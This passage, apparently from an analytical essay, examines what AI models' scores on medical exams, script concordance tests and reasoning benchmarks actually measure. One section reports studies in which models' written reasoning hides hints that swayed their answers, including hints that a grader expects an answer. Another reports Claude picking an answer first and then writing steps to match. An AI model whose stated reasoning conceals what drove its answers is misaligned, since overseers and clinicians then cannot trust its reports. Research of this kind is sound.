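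Other researchers pointed out similar limits when the paper came out. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, who studies machine learning at the University of Surrey, objected to the press release's reference to "emergency room decisions" because the model had only supplied second opinions. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that the paper doesn't analyse which patients the model got wrong. If its mistakes were concentrated among, say, elderly patients, the average would not show it.

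Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They write that emergency doctors mostly have to decide how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and where to send the patient, and that the exact diagnosis often matters less. They also caution that the model worked only from text, and that tidy cases written for teaching may overstate how well models handle real records.

Adam Rodman, one of the paper's senior authors, defended a narrower claim in an interview with Narang (2026) for *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* He said the study shows that the models' diagnostic performance isn't just a product of artificial cases, because it holds up on real clinical data. He added that this doesn't mean deploying a model would improve care. In his view, models are good at combining information that a physician has gathered,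 but not at gathering it from an examination, old records and calls to colleagues. Rodman answers the worry about artificial cases, but the interview doesn't discuss Li's objection to the management rubric.

### How a script concordance test works

Medical educators developed script concordance tests to assess reasoning in situations where experts may reasonably disagree. The "scripts" are the mental pictures of typical illnesses that doctors are thought to build with experience. Each item gives a short scenario and a hypothesis, then adds a new fact. The test-taker rates how the fact should change the likelihood of the hypothesis, on a five-point scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

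In an invented item, a 45-year-old woman has sudden chest pain and is short of breath. You are considering a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. You then learn that she got off a ten-hour flight yesterday. How does this change the likelihood of an embolism?

There is no official answer. The test's makers give the item to a panel of experienced doctors and count their votes. Under the usual method, an answer earns

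credit = votes for that answer / votes for the most popular answer

Suppose that 15 doctors vote as follows:

| Answer | Votes | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2, much less likely | 0 | 0 |
| −1, less likely | 0 | 0 |
| 0, no change | 2 | 0.22 |
| +1, more likely | 9 | 1 |
| +2, much more likely | 4 | 0.44 |

A long flight raises the risk of a clot, but most people who have just flown don't have one, so most of the panel chooses +1. A candidate who chooses +2 gets less than half a point.

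Even the panel members would average only about 0.75 on this item if they took their own test, since (9 × 1 + 4 × 0.44 + 2 × 0.22)/15 ≈ 0.75. A score of 68% on a script concordance test can therefore be close to an expert's score, although it would be far below one on a medical licensing exam. For this reason, comparing a model's script concordance score with its own score on a multiple-choice exam is misleading, and the useful comparison is with people who took the same items.

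### Where the models ranked

McCoy, Swamy and colleagues (2025) assembled 750 such questions for *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* The questions came from ten sets used in different countries and specialties. Nine of the sets had never been released, so models are unlikely to have memorised many of the questions. Across the ten sets, the researchers had answers from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians.

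The preprint tested four models, and the version in the journal *NEJM AI* tested ten. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises the results of the journal version. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. o1-preview scored 58.2%, DeepSeek-R1 55.5% and an early release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.1%. The models matched or beat the students on several of the ten sets, but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

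McCoy and colleagues also found that the models that reason at length before answering chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely. These models treated new facts as more important than the panels did, and often changed their assessment when a fact should have made no difference. According to ICT&health's *Study* (2025), they had particular trouble with red herrings, irrelevant details that an experienced doctor would ignore. The models tended to make up a reason why the detail mattered.

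PcMED Project's summary suggests that training models to reason step by step may make them less flexible when a case is uncertain. The scores only partly support this. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, beat o1-preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but o3, which does, came first.

### What agreement with a panel measures

A script concordance test scores answers by their agreement with a panel of experts, which is an odd measure for a test-taker who might be better than the panel. An answer that no panel member gave earns nothing, even if it is right. This rarely matters for students, who are seldom right when a whole panel of senior doctors is wrong, but it matters a great deal when testing whether a model reasons better than doctors. The test can show that a model falls short of experts, but it can show that a model surpasses them only if the model agrees with the experts more often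 than they agree with one another.

The choice of panel also affects what a score means. Panels of doctors are expensive, and *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* tried using six language models as the panel for a 32-item test. A high score against such a panel would show only that a model agrees with other models.

Another objection concerns extreme answers. Suppose half the items on a test have the same votes as the invented item in the table (2 for 0, 9 for +1 and 4 for +2). On the other half, the new fact supports the hypothesis more strongly, and the panel gives 1 vote to 0, 6 to +1 and 8 to +2. Two candidates can tell that every new fact supports the hypothesis, but not how strongly. One always answers +1 and the other always answers +2.

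- The candidate who always answers +1 gets full credit on the first half and 6/8 on the second, for an average of about 88%.
- The candidate who always answers +2 gets 4/9 on the first half and full credit on the second, for an average of about 72%.

They know the same amount, but their scores differ by 15 points. Someone who answers +1 is never more than one step away from a panel that leans towards the hypothesis, so moderate answers are safer. Candidates who know this can raise their scores by avoiding the ends of the scale.

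Part of the models' shortfall may therefore come from how they use the scale. "Much more likely" has no agreed meaning, so a model might choose +2 for the same change in probability that a doctor would call +1. A model and a doctor with the same beliefs would then get different scores, which would be a failure of measurement invariance. The researchers could check how much this matters by recoding each model's ±2 answers as ±1 and rescoring them.

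The models' answers on red herrings are harder to attribute to how they interpret the scale. A test-taker who thinks a fact is irrelevant should answer 0 however they understand the other points. When a model answers +1 instead, its answer conflicts with the panel's judgment that the fact is irrelevant. The panel could be wrong, but doctors seem better placed than most people to know which details they can safely ignore. The red-herring answers in McCoy and colleagues' study are therefore better evidence of a real weakness in reasoning than the total scores.

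### Newer models on similar questions

Nobody appears to have published scores for the leading models of late 2026 on McCoy's 750 questions. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest substitute, and its 2026 revision includes GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. McCoy and Rodman co-wrote it. Emergency physicians wrote 194 cases from real patients' notes. At each step, the model received a new piece of evidence, rated how it affected one of several possible diagnoses on the scale from −2 to +2, and ranked the diagnoses again.

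Instead of counting a panel's votes, the researchers compared each model with a consensus of two physicians, with a third to settle disagreements. Their main statistic is a weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ)/(Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = |i − j|/4

Oᵢⱼ is how often the physicians answered i when the model answered j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often that would happen by chance. The weight w makes bigger disagreements count for more. When the model answers +2, the disagreement counts for a quarter as much if the physicians answer +1 as it does if they answer −2. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

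Seven of the eight models scored between 0.65 and 0.69, and Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4 scored 0.54. The highest score, 0.691, came from o4-mini, one of the older models. GPT-5.2 scored 0.677 without extended reasoning and 0.676 with it. At least on this task, neither newer models nor extended reasoning brought an obvious improvement.

It is less clear whether these scores are below a physician's. The two physicians gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time, and the paper doesn't report their agreement as a weighted kappa. It does give a comparison for the final ranking of the diagnoses, where the physicians' rankings correlated at 0.766 with each other and the best model's correlated at 0.634 with the consensus. This suggests the models were still behind, though two physicians are a small sample for setting a human standard.

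Seven of the eight models Mehandru and colleagues tested did worse at diagnosis when they received all the evidence at once than when they received it in stages. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, for instance, got 61.9% right with everything at once and 70.1% in stages. This doesn't fit well with the paper's explanation that the models' mistakes come from difficulty updating their beliefs step by step. If updating were the main problem, removing the need for it should have helped.

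Another 2026 study, by Arya Rao and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, also gave models each case in stages, starting with basic facts such as age, sex and symptoms and later adding examination findings and laboratory results. They tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, on 29 published cases, and medical students graded the responses. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the information, but failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis early on.

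This seems to contradict the emergency experiment, where o1's lead over physicians was largest at triage, when it had the least information. Scoring may explain some of the difference. In the emergency experiment, a list of diagnoses succeeded if one of them was right or very close, and Rao's graders may have required more to call a list appropriate.

The studies also make different comparisons. Mass General Brigham's account compares the models' early answers with their later ones and gives no physician scores for the same cases. Early diagnosis is hard for physicians too. The two internists in the emergency experiment included the right diagnosis for only about half of the patients at triage, so a model can do badly at this stage and still do better than a doctor. Rao's results support the hospital group's advice not to leave models unsupervised, but they don't show that physicians would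 have written better lists.

### Two tests of the same model

Educators and researchers use both kinds of test on physicians, whose training and experience tend to raise both scores. A physician who scored 89% on the management cases, when colleagues typically scored 34%, would surprise people by scoring below senior residents on a script concordance test. o1-preview scored high on the management cases but not on the script concordance test, much like the test-taker in the imaginary profession who had an expert's knowledge but not necessarily an expert's judgement.

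Both scores could be accurate. Naming worthwhile steps and judging how much a new fact matters are different skills, and o1-preview may have been better than physicians at the first and worse at the second. If it tended to treat every detail as important, that habit could have raised its score on a rubric with 22 items and lowered its score on a test full of red herrings.

Alternatively, the rubric may have overstated the model's clinical reasoning by ignoring its unnecessary suggestions, and the panel scoring may have understated it by penalising answers at the ends of the scale.

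The probability experiment helps here because it resembles a script concordance test with a different answer key. It, too, asked how a test result changes the likelihood of a disease, but the researchers took the correct ranges from published medical evidence instead of a vote. They could then compare o1-preview with 553 practitioners, including residents, attending physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. These are the median estimates for three of the cases, after a positive test:

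| Disease | Range from the evidence | o1-preview | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac ischemia (poor blood flow to the heart) | 2–11% | 10.9% | 70% |
| Breast cancer | 3–9% | 2.8% | 50% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–8.3% | 90% | 80% |

In the heart case, the practitioners' median estimate rose from 10% before the test to 70% after it, while o1-preview's rose from 5% to 10.9%. On a script concordance test, those practitioners would probably have answered +2 and the model +1. A panel that reasoned like them would have given the model a lower score, even though its answer was closer to the evidence. Real panels consist of experienced specialists, who may estimate better than this mixed group, but Brodeur and colleagues' result shows that agreeing with clinicians is not always the same as being right.

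The urinary infection case is a reason not to excuse the model altogether. In that case, o1-preview's estimate jumped from 15% to 90%, when the evidence supported no more than 8.3%. This is the overreaction to new information that McCoy and colleagues described, and we can identify it without a panel's opinion. The practitioners made nearly the same mistake, so a panel of similar practitioners would have given the model full credit for its answer.

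The tests also rank OpenAI's models differently. In the emergency experiment, o1 outperformed GPT-4o, but on the script concordance questions GPT-4o beat o1-preview by almost six points. The finished o1 may have been better than its preview, which could account for part of the reversal. Still, a hospital choosing between these models at the time could have chosen differently depending on which test it used.

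## Checking whether a model answers as experts do

A total score doesn't show how a model arrived at its answers, which is partly why o1-preview's results on the two clinical tests fit more than one explanation. Researchers look for clues in the questions a model gets wrong, the reasoning it writes out, and its internal workings. If these clues suggest that the model works much as experts do, evidence collected from people becomes more relevant to its score.

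### Which questions people and models find hard

A model that answers questions the way people do should mostly get the same questions wrong. To check this, researchers calculate the share of people and the share of models that answered each question correctly, then correlate the two. They usually report Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if the questions have the same order of difficulty for people and models, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

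García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, checked whether models answer as experts do on the exams that Spain uses to select candidates for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The January 2026 exams had 839 valid questions with four options each. The researchers tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku), each with both a neutral and an "expert" prompt. They ran each of these 12 configurations on the exams once.

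The best configuration scored 94.8%. The average candidate scored between 56% and 65% on the three exams with published figures. On the 828 questions with complete data, ρ was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.45), and it ranged from 0.30 in medicine to 0.49 in psychology. So the models tended to have more trouble with questions that candidates found harder, but there were many exceptions, including 147 questions that all 12 configurations answered correctly and fewer than half of the candidates got right.

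To judge whether 0.40 is low, García-Hidalgo and colleagues simulated models that were simply better candidates. In the simulation, each question has one difficulty for everybody, and the models have the same advantage, Δ, on every question:

odds that a model answers correctly = e^Δ × odds that a candidate does

For example, an advantage that raises the rate of correct answers on a question from 50% to 95% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 19. The same advantage would raise a 20% rate to about 83%, so the questions that are hardest for the candidates would still be hardest for the models.

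Over 2,000 runs, the simulation gave an average ρ of 0.63, and no run gave a value as low as 0.40. It produced only about 51 questions that were hard for candidates but that the models answered perfectly, compared with 147 in the real data. The models were therefore not just better candidates in this simple sense. The researchers caution that other explanations based on a single underlying ability might still fit. The 12 configurations also came from only four models, whose shared quirks could have lowered the correlation.

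Studies of other medical exams mostly found slightly weaker correlations. Wojtas, Pak and Górski (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in the Polish State Specialization Examination*, gave five models 240 questions from two sittings of Poland's specialist exam in anaesthesiology and found correlations of 0.36 and 0.35. The models' answers were correct 87.4% of the time on questions that at least half of the doctors got right, and 66.3% of the time on the rest.

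*Psychometric Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence Performance* tested five models on 199 questions from exams that trainee cardiologists take during residency. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86.4%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 82.9% and GPT-5.4 82.4%, while two open-source models scored 53.3% and 18.6%. The correlation with human results was about 0.25 to 0.30. The three leading models answered 92% to 96% of the easy questions correctly and 65% to 74% of the hard ones.

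The cardiology study concludes that "the same psychometric characteristics" shape human and AI results. García-Hidalgo and colleagues found a stronger correlation but treated it as a reason for caution. The results hardly conflict. A correlation of 0.3 can be impressive compared with zero and still fall well short of what a better candidate of the same kind would produce. The Spanish study is more informative because it estimated the correlation such a candidate would produce.

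*Assessing the Efficacy of Ortho GPT* (Pohlmann, Glienke and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with final-year medical students on 207 orthopaedic questions, each answered by about 180 students. The students' results were almost uncorrelated with those of Ortho GPT, a specialised model (−0.004), and ChatGPT (−0.064). Pohlmann and colleagues suggest that models rely on "linguistic and associative reasoning" while people solve problems conceptually, but a correlation near zero can't show what kind of reasoning a model uses.

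There is also reason to doubt their statistics, because they report values above 9 for Cohen's g, which measures how far a proportion is from one half and so can't exceed 0.5. If they also made a mistake such as matching the students' results to the wrong questions, that alone could have hidden a correlation. The models were also older than those in the other studies. I don't think this study outweighs the three that found a modest correlation.

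None of these studies shows which questions established experts find hard, because their participants were students, trainees and exam candidates. GPQA Diamond can't show this either, because its filter removed almost all the differences in how hard experts found the questions, leaving little to compare with a model's results.

### Why near-perfect scores leave little to compare

All 12 configurations in the Spanish study answered 668 of the 828 questions correctly. Those questions are tied as the models' easiest, so they say nothing about which of them the models find harder. If a share t of the questions is tied at the top, and the models' order matches the human order perfectly otherwise, the highest possible correlation is about

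ρ_max = √(1 − t³)

With 668 of 828 questions tied, t is 0.807 and the maximum is about 0.69, so the observed 0.40 is closer to the maximum than it looks. For a single model that scores 96%, the maximum is only 0.34, even if all its mistakes are on the questions that people find hardest. It would be badly wrong to conclude from a correlation of 0.3 that such a model works nothing like a person.

Dropping the tied questions doesn't solve the problem. On the 150 Spanish questions that some configurations got right and others got wrong, ρ was 0.28, but this small set leaves out nearly all the questions that were easy for the models.

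Test developers face the same problem when they try out new questions on models instead of people. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) explains that estimates of difficulty become unreliable when nearly all the simulated test-takers answer correctly. It cites a study in which ten models consistently underestimated the difficulty of a 1,031-question Brazilian exam. Smaller models sometimes match people's results better than larger ones, but a researcher who switches to a smaller model is no longer studying the one that outscored the experts.

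### Which wrong answers they choose

Wrong answers can reveal more than right ones, because two test-takers who choose the same wrong option may share a misconception. The models in the Spanish study made 672 errors, and in 63.7% of them the model chose the wrong option that was most popular with candidates. Choosing at random among three wrong options would pick that option 33% of the time.

However, some wrong options are more tempting than others. García-Hidalgo and colleagues calculated how often the models would have chosen the most popular wrong option if they had spread their errors across the wrong options in the same proportions as the candidates did. The expected rate was 64.9%, almost the same as the actual rate. So when a model got a question wrong, it chose much as a candidate who got it wrong would have.

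The researchers conclude that the models' wrong answers show neither misconceptions shared with human candidates nor a clear difference from them. A candidate might choose a wrong option because of a common misunderstanding, while a model might choose the same option because its wording resembles a textbook's description of the right answer. The 672 errors are also less varied than their number suggests, because every configuration missed the same ten questions. Those questions account for 120 of the errors, and a faulty answer key could explain some of them.

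The models were much better than candidates at avoiding popular mistakes. On another set of 147 questions, which partly overlaps with the earlier one, the candidates' most common choice was a wrong option. On average, 24.4% of candidates answered these questions correctly, while 79.5% of the models' answers were correct.

When the models answered incorrectly in the cardiology study, they chose the same wrong options as the trainees 31% to 53% of the time. If each question had three wrong options and the study counted matches with the one trainees chose most often, the lower figure would be no better than chance.

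Again, a high score leaves few errors to study. A model that scores 96% on GPQA Diamond makes about eight. Suppose we knew the most tempting wrong option on each of those questions. A model that chose among the three wrong options at random would still match at least five of the eight about 9% of the time, so even five matches would be weak evidence that a model makes experts' mistakes.

### Answering without the picture

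Some questions on the Spanish exams came with an image, such as a scan. On the medical exam, the models received the images and answered 89.9% of these questions correctly, compared with 96.6% of the others. On the nursing and pharmacy exams, the researchers' automated system sent only the text, and the models answered 71.2% of the image questions correctly, compared with 95.1% of the others.

The missing images seem to have lowered the models' scores, but 71.2% is still far above the 25% expected from guessing. Most of these questions evidently didn't require the model to interpret the image, so a correct answer to an image question is poor evidence that a model can read the image. The result doesn't show that the models used a method people wouldn't, because a nurse might also have answered many of the questions from the text alone, and nobody gave candidates a text-only version. The comparison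 covers only 24 image questions with the images and 24 without, and the exams also differed in subject.

García-Hidalgo and colleagues also checked whether the models relied on surface cues, such as the length of each option. Always choosing the longest option would have scored 34.6%, because question writers tend to give the right answer more detail. But the models scored only slightly higher on questions that could be answered from surface cues than on the rest (93.2% against 91.7%), and candidates also found the questions with these cues easier. After allowing for that, the researchers found no clear sign that the models depended on the cues.

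### Differential item functioning

A correlation describes a whole test, but researchers may want to know whether one question works differently for models. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when it is easier for one group than for another among members with the same overall ability. To look for DIF, researchers match people from the two groups on ability, usually by their test scores, and compare how they did on the question.

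A question with DIF isn't necessarily a bad one. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial on the method, describes a question about childhood illnesses in a Czech medical school's admission test. Women did better on it than men of the same overall ability, probably because they had spent more time with children. The examiners kept the question because doctors need to know about childhood illnesses.

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, applied the method to students and chatbots. For each question, they fitted this logistic regression:

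log[P/(1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

P is the probability of a correct answer. R is the test-taker's score on all the other questions, used as a proxy for ability. G is 0 for a person and 1 for a chatbot. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, people and chatbots of equal ability do equally well on the question. If β₂ is 1.1 and β₃ is zero, a chatbot's odds of answering correctly are about three times (e^1.1) those of an equally able person. If the person has a 50% chance of answering correctly, the chatbot has a 75% chance. If β₃ is not zero, the advantage grows, shrinks or reverses as ability rises.

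The researchers used a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high school students had taken. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took it 20 times each. The two groups had similar overall scores, but the regression flagged ten questions, four of them easier for the chatbots and six harder. On a question about the conservation of matter, the chatbots were right 97.9% of the time and the students 48.4%. On a question that required reading a diagram of particles in a solution, the chatbots scored 66.7% and the students 96.8%.

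Two chemistry experts then studied the flagged questions and concluded that the chatbots did well when a question called for strict rules, and badly when it depended on a picture, a long calculation or something the wording only implied. Their conclusion is plausible, but they knew which group each question favoured and didn't examine the unflagged questions, so they may have found patterns that aren't there.

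An older method, Mantel–Haenszel, flagged every question that the regression did, but always in the opposite direction. This looks like a labelling mistake, and the raw scores on the chemistry questions agree with the regression. Zeinfeld and colleagues also replaced the chatbots with random groups of students 50 times to see how often each method wrongly flagged a question. The regression did so much less often, although one of the ten chemistry questions it had flagged turned out to be unreliable. Another limitation is that 20 runs of one chatbot are not 20 independent test-takers.

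DIF analysis has two limitations that matter more for a model that beats the experts. It needs people and models of similar ability, and Zeinfeld and colleagues had to discard students whose scores fell outside the chatbots' range. If a model scores higher than every expert, there is nobody to match it with. (García-Hidalgo and colleagues couldn't run the analysis for a different reason. They had only totals for each question, not individual candidates' answers.)

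DIF analysis also can't detect an advantage that is the same on every question. Suppose a model saw the whole exam in training, and this raised its chance of success equally on every question. Its total score would rise too, so researchers would match it with more able people, and no single question would look unusual. Finding no DIF therefore doesn't establish measurement invariance between people and models.

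### What a model writes about its reasoning

Psychologists can ask people how they reach their answers. In a think-aloud protocol, test-takers say what they are thinking as they work, and researchers note whether they solve the problem, recall a fact or eliminate options. Interviews can also show that a wrong answer had little to do with the ability being tested. *Checking Equity* cites students who failed maths questions on a test but solved them in interviews. One was still learning English and had trouble with words that have several meanings, such as "tip".

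A reasoning model's written steps look much like a person thinking aloud, but they can affect the model's answer because it produces each word from the text so far. Researchers have cut this reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it to see whether the answer changes, and found that the effect depends heavily on the task. Even when the reasoning influences the answer, it can leave out other things that influenced it. People's reports have gaps too, since people don't notice everything that affects their decisions.

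Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested how often models' written reasoning leaves out an influence that the researcher knows about. Twelve open-weight models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, including all of GPQA Diamond, then answered them again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. If a model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as an influence and checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged it.

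| Hint | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, but they depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. The figures above come from an AI judge that checked whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method, which counted many simple mentions as acknowledgements, raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. Apparently, models often mentioned the professor and then presented the answer as their own conclusion.

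An earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues in 2025 found lower rates, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and suggests that more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a looser definition explain the difference. None of these percentages is a fixed property of a model.

A model's final answer is an even less complete account of what influenced it than its reasoning is. By a rough keyword count, mentions of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93% of the reasoning and none of the final answers. A doctor who reads only the explanation given with an answer could therefore miss an influence that the full reasoning would have revealed.

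These hints pointed to wrong answers, but a high score depends on what leads a model to right ones. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 worked on 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. The study covers only one model and one kind of puzzle, but if other models behave similarly, their written reasoning is least complete about what helps them reach right answers, which is what a reader needs to know to explain a high score.

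García-Hidalgo and colleagues analyzed 238 correct answers from GPT-5.2. An AI judge classified the model's explanations as mainly factual recall in 59.2% of cases, clinical reasoning in 35.3% and elimination of options in 5%. On the medical exam, clinical reasoning was the most common, at 62%. These results are hard to interpret because no clinician checked the labels, and the explanations may not mention everything that affected the answers. The model could easily have used elimination in more than 5% of cases, given how much models' medical scores fall when researchers hide the options.

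Reading a model's reasoning can still be worthwhile. A medical error or open reliance on a cue is a reason to look more closely at the score. Sound reasoning is weaker evidence, because it may not mention what influenced the model's answer.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Researchers can sometimes check a model's explanation against the task itself. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did so in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a set of 480 visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC isn't an expert-validated test, because the puzzles test simple ideas, such as "above and below", and the human participants were online volunteers. But the same question arises, because OpenAI's o3 outscored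 people, 77.1% to 73%.

The models had to state their rule as well as produce the new grid. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the grids with each colour written as a number. Its rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong grid. In another puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the least frequent values and choose the second smallest of them, which happened to give the right answer.

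When o3 could also run Python code, it scored 75.6%. About 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's, a difference that can't be seen from the scores alone.

The size of the gap is less certain. Beger and colleagues couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers. If all of those had been unintended or wrong, the human figure would have been about 25%, nearly the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since many were just unclear, but the real gap could be a good deal smaller than 20 points. People also saw pictures where o3 saw numbers, and they might have found numerical patterns too if given the numbers.

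The models also may not have used the rules they stated. o3's rule matched the grid it produced in 98.1% of cases, which makes its rules more credible than vague explanations. But a model could produce a grid in some other way and then find a rule that describes it. When o3 tried 48 of the puzzles three times, its rule fell into the same category (intended, unintended or wrong) all three times in only 54.3% of cases, so a single run doesn't show that a model has a consistent way of solving a puzzle.

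An unintended rule matters because it can give different answers from the intended rule. Changing the colours in a puzzle shouldn't affect someone who removes the top and bottom objects, but it could easily cause errors in a model that sorts shapes by the numbers that represent their colours. Researchers can test for such a rule by altering the puzzle, without relying on the model's explanation.

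The study also found cases in which the score understated how well a model had identified the rules. When o3 received the puzzles as images and could run code, it produced the right grid 29.2% of the time but stated the intended rule 40.0% of the time. It often misread the size of the grid or the position of an object, so it could understand the rule and still fail to apply it.

### Looking inside the model

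Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computation so that they don't have to rely on the model's own account of what it did. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a medical example from work on Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. The model read a description of a pregnant patient and had to suggest another symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances, which can be a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure.

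The researchers drew an attribution graph to find out how the model reached its answer. Each point in the graph is a feature, a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponds to some concept. Lines between the points show which features helped activate which others. The first version of such a graph has millions of lines, so researchers must simplify it before they can read it.

The lines from the symptoms in the description to "visual disturbances" passed through features for preeclampsia, which the description didn't name. If the model had only learned that certain words tend to appear together, the lines should have run straight from the symptoms to that phrase. Features for other possible diagnoses, such as gallbladder disease, were also active. This looks somewhat like a doctor's differential diagnosis.

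The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features, and the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits the gallbladder diagnosis. This change in the answer is much stronger evidence than the features' activity alone, because a feature can be active without affecting the answer. A difficulty correlation or a written explanation can't provide this kind of causal evidence.

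Even so, the example covers only one type of case in one model, which is much older and smaller than the leading models of 2026. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* concludes that such a graph can justify only "local" trust, meaning trust in this kind of diagnosis for this kind of patient. The model might reach its answer to each exam question by a different route. Researchers also have no similar graph of a doctor's brain, so they can only compare the model with theories of how doctors think, and experts sometimes recognise a disease at once and sometimes work through the alternatives.

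Researchers in the same programme have also found that a model's written steps can be misleading. In one maths example from Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Claude chose the final number first and then worked out steps that would lead to it. A teacher reading those steps would probably have thought that Claude had used them to reach the number.

### What a match or a mismatch means

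A pocket calculator multiplies two seven-digit numbers as easily as two single-digit numbers, while most people find the seven-digit problem far harder. This difference shows that the calculator uses a different process, but not that it is worse at multiplication. Likewise, models that correctly answer questions most Spanish candidates get wrong may know more or be less prone to a common misconception.

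Researchers first have to rule out more ordinary explanations for a mismatch. Models may have received a question without its image, or a correlation may be low because the models made so few errors. Two doctors from different specialties would also find different questions hard, even if they reasoned in the same way, because they know different things. Once researchers have ruled out these explanations, Embretson's argument applies, and people's results become a poor guide to what else the model can do.

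A model and people may find the same questions hard even if they answer them in different ways. Badly worded questions are hard for everyone. Rare diseases may be hard for trainees because they have seen few patients with them, and for models because their training data contains few descriptions of them. Researchers could separate these two causes by testing both on diseases that doctors seldom see but textbooks discuss at length. If a model does well on those and trainees don't, their similar results on other rare diseases probably had different causes.

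## What scores above the experts have predicted outside the test

Evidence about how a model reaches its answers is hard to collect and often fits more than one explanation. A more direct approach is to gather criterion evidence by giving the model work that was not in the test and seeing how well it does. Exam boards gather this kind of evidence for people when they compare doctors' exam marks with how those doctors later treat patients.

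### Predicting without an explanation

In the imaginary profession, nobody could tell what a model's knowledge (K) implied about its judgement (J). Suppose researchers measured both in 20 models and found that J rose steadily with K. They could then use K to predict J in the next model, even without knowing why the two rose together. An unintended rule would cause no trouble as long as it kept working on the tasks people wanted done. But the prediction could fail if developers trained models differently, or if new tasks called for a kind of judgement the researchers hadn't measured.

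If a model scores 96% on a test and then does related work well, it clearly has some of the ability that people hoped the score reflected. But this one success doesn't show that scores predict performance, because a model that scored 70% might have done the work just as well. To find out whether they do, researchers need to compare models with a range of scores.

Saturated tests no longer provide that range. Let r be the correlation, across all models, between test scores and performance on the work. Let u be the spread of the leading models' scores divided by the spread of all models' scores. If the relationship is a straight line with the same amount of scatter everywhere, the correlation among the leading models is

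r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.8 and u = 0.2, r′ is only about 0.26. So a test can be a good guide for comparing a 2024 model with a 2026 model, but a poor one for choosing between two 2026 models.

It also matters whether a model does the work alone or a person does it with the model's help. A model that does well alone may be of little use as an assistant, because the person may ask it the wrong questions, ignore good advice or lack the skill to act on it.

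### Mathematics

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that very high scores can carry over to new work. FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, consists of difficult problems whose answers a program can check. Its hardest set, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on it. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports that GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem still unsolved by AI in September 2026. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. OpenAI gives the model's score as 98%.

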